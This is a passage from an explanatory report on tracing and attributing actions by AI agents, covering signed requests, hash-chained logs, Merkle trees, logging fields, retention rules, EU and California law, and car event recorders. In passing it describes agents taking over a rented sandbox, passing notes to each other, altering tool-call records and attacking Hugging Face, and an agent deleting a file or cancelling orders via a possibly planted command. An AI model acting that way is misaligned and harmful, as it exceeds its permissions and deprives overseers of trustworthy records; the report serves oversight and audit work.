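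Signatures could have shortened the search for the operator in July. If the requests that Hugging Face rejected on July 10 had carried a signature with a run number, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI about that run. But the requests that agents sent from the rented sandbox they had taken over would have been unsigned, and they would hardly have stood out because most web traffic is unsigned. Signed requests are good evidence about agents whose operators control their internet access, but those agents are the least likely to cause this kind of incident.

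Identifiers also do not show intent. E's token would be equally valid if Dana had typed "cancel the orders", if E had taken the idea from C's note, or if a customer's email had contained a planted command. The list of permitted actions comes closest to showing intent, because it records what Dana allowed in advance. But people often allow much more than they want done, so permission to cancel orders does not show that Dana asked for these 200 to be cancelled.

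### A log that reveals tampering

Good identifiers are of little use if somebody can rewrite the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short number computed from data, and with a good method nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same number. In a chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash.

The case of the missing file gives a log with three entries. Real systems use methods such as SHA-256, whose results can be 78 digits long, but a toy version shows the principle. Suppose that a program has turned the text of each entry into a number *m*, and that the hash is the remainder after dividing by 997:

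*H*ᵢ = (31 × *H*ᵢ₋₁ + *m*ᵢ) mod 997, with *H*₀ = 0

For the second entry this is 31 × 120 + 345 = 4,065, which leaves a remainder of 77. Suppose somebody edits the first entry to hide who wrote the note, which changes its number from 120 to 121.

| Entry | *m* | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Second agent writes the note | 120, then 121 | 120 | 121 |
| 2. First agent reads the note | 345 | 77 | 108 |
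| 3. First agent deletes the file | 678 | 74 | 38 |

The edit changes every later hash, including the last. But somebody who controls the whole log can recalculate all three hashes and leave a chain that looks consistent. Giving the last hash to an outsider makes such changes detectable. If an auditor wrote down 74 that night and the log now ends in 38, the log has changed. The auditor's copy would also show if someone had cut the last entry, since the log would then end in 77.

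A long chain is slow to check because the auditor has to recalculate it from a point they trust. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the computer hashes each one to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, then hashes *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, and then hashes those two results together to get a single number, the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company supplies the entry, *d* and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. The auditor can calculate the rest and compare the result with the root.

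The saving is large for long logs. For the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline, a proof for one action would need at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes with SHA-256. For a log of a billion entries, it would need at most 30 hashes. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Certificate Transparency, which browsers use to catch wrongly issued website certificates, works this way.

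A company can also use a Merkle tree to disclose one entry and prove that it is authentic without revealing the others. The company should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, so that an outsider can't guess a short entry, such as "approved", and confirm the guess from the hash.

Both methods preserve an entry that was false when the system wrote it, like the altered tool-call records from July, and neither detects an action that was never logged, because it leaves no gap. Comparing the log with one from a separate system can reveal both problems. If the package store received 1,000 requests from a run and the harness logged 990, ten are missing from the harness log, even if its hashes are valid.

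### What to record for each action

An investigator needs at least seven pieces of information about an action to trace it through the provenance graph. Two published lists give some idea of how many of these a company is likely to have. The first is OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (April 2026 version). OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its operations, and a span is the record of one operation. The second is Ezell and colleagues' list of what they think incident reports and company archives should contain.

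| Field | Why an investigator needs it | OpenTelemetry's agent spans | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | To find the right transcript | Agent and conversation identifiers, where available | Session identifiers |
| Model version | To replay the run | Names of the model requested and the model that replied; agent version | Exact model and system version, with settings such as the random seed |
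| Parent message | To find what prompted the action | Only if the company turns on message recording | Complete inputs and outputs of every component |
| Input source | To tell a person from an agent or a document | A data source identifier; roles such as "user" and "tool" in recorded messages | User prompts and external information as separate items |
| Credential | To establish whose authority the agent used | No field | How the agent gained access to each tool |
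| Approval | To establish who allowed the action | No field | No separate item |
| Time | To put events in order | Start and end of each span | Timestamps |

The most serious gap in the OpenTelemetry conventions is probably the parent message. The conventions leave recording of messages and system instructions off by default, partly because these are likely to contain personal data. A company that kept the default settings could know which model ran, how many tokens it used and whether it ended in an error, but have no record of the instructions it received.

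The roles in recorded messages can also mislead. When a coordinating agent calls a worker agent, the software often delivers the request in the "user" role, as though a person had typed it. An investigator who counted "user" messages as human instructions would wrongly conclude that a person had been directing a system that no one had touched for hours. The input source field therefore has to record who or what wrote the text.

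A company can add its own fields for credentials and approvals, but other companies' tools won't recognise them. The conventions are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had not made an official release by August 21.

Ezell and colleagues come closer to what an investigation needs, particularly on credentials. They distinguish credentials from the user, credentials from the developer and accounts the agent created itself. They would also have companies keep the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, which would help with replays. But they leave out approvals. An approval might be in the complete logs, but an investigator would have to search for it and then work out whether a person or another agent had given it. A separate field for the approver's identity would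 show this immediately.

Monitoring software often keeps only a sample of its records to save space. A sample is enough for measuring how fast a service responds, but it is unsuitable for attribution. If a company keeps one run in ten, there is a 90% chance that it has no record of the run that caused the damage.

### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Ezell and colleagues mention storage costs as one reason why companies delete logs early. For text, the cost is small. Anthropic's search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. If each had 100,000 tokens at four bytes per token, they would fill about 192 terabytes, which would cost under $4,000 a month at two cents per gigabyte. (The length and price are assumptions.)

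Careless logging can multiply the storage that transcripts need. A model receives its whole context again at every step, so a harness that saves the full input each time will store the same early messages thousands of times. Storing each message once and referring to it by its hash takes less space. Copies of disks and memory take far more space than text. At 10 gigabytes per run, saving the disks of the 1,300 runs in the Hugging Face case would take 13 terabytes, over a thousand times more than the text of their transcripts under the same assumptions about tokens. Companies may reasonably keep the text of every run and save the disks only after an alert.

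Privacy is a stronger reason to delete logs. Agents read people's emails, medical records and bank statements, and a complete log contains all of it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. For agents that do riskier work, such as handling money, they suggest a longer period from the start. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the company keeps nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

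The Hugging Face case suggests that a 30-day retention period is too short. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, which was 69 days after the first note on the May board and 91 days after agents first wrote a file to the store. These were OpenAI's own research runs, so keeping the records longer would not have affected customers' privacy, but an agent in a customer's office could leave notes for just as long before anybody noticed. One compromise is to delete the contents of messages after a month and keep the identifiers, times, approvals and hashes for longer. An investigator could still see which runs had exchanged messages and check any copy found elsewhere against its hash.

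Trade secrets are mostly in a different part of the record, including system prompts, harness code and chains of thought. Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators work with this material on the company's premises or through restricted access to the model. A company can also give an outsider the root hash of its log every day, which reveals nothing about the contents. If it later has to show some entries to an investigator, it can prove that it hasn't changed them since it shared the hash.

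### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on such records, but its main logging duties do not apply yet. They require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

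Six months would have been long enough to preserve the first traces in the Hugging Face case. But for most high-risk systems, the Act specifies only the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, and not the fields. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The last item is close to an approval field and would be useful for agents in general.

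Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Until they inform the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is sensible for attribution, but responders who need to stop an attack may find it hard to follow.

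Since August 2, 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2, 2026. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets a five-day limit for first reports of serious cybersecurity breaches. A draft that Ezell and colleagues quote also asked for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, which a company could hardly supply without most of the seven fields. It is less clear whether these duties cover a model like the one behind most of the July attack, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

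Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

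A developer could meet all four requirements without stating how many agents took part or who instructed them. The definition is also narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only under the part about deception, if at all.

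### The recorder in an automated car

Carmakers faced a simpler version of the attribution problem when cars began to steer themselves. After a crash, the driver and the manufacturer may blame each other. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane, therefore requires a recorder to establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

The recorder logs when the system switched on, when and how the driver switched it off or overrode it, when and why the system asked the driver to take over, and when the system began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. Each entry has a date and a time to the second, and the software version must be identifiable. The data must survive a severe crash, and the manufacturer must protect them against manipulation.

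In an invented crash, the entries might be:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:14:02 | System activated |
| 08:31:40 | System asks the driver to take over, because of an unplanned event |
| 08:31:46 | Driver turns the wheel and the system switches off |
| 08:31:49 | Collision |

The driver had been in control of the steering for about three seconds, but a court might still decide that the system's takeover alert came too late.

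Such a record is tiny. A note to the regulation mentions a recommended capacity of 2,500 timestamps for six months of use, or about 14 a day. The record contains no video or account of the system's reasoning, so it raises few of the privacy problems of a full transcript. A similar recorder for agents could log each time a person started a run, sent it a message, approved a step, changed its permissions or stopped it. If the recorder ran on a machine that neither the agents nor the run's operator could alter, a period with no entries would be strong evidence that nobody had directed the run through the ordinary channels during that time.

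A car's recorder can treat control as passing from one party to the other at a definite moment. But a person who gives an agent an order at nine in the morning may still be directing it at midnight, without having touched anything since. A recorder for agents would therefore have to keep the wording of each instruction as well as its time.
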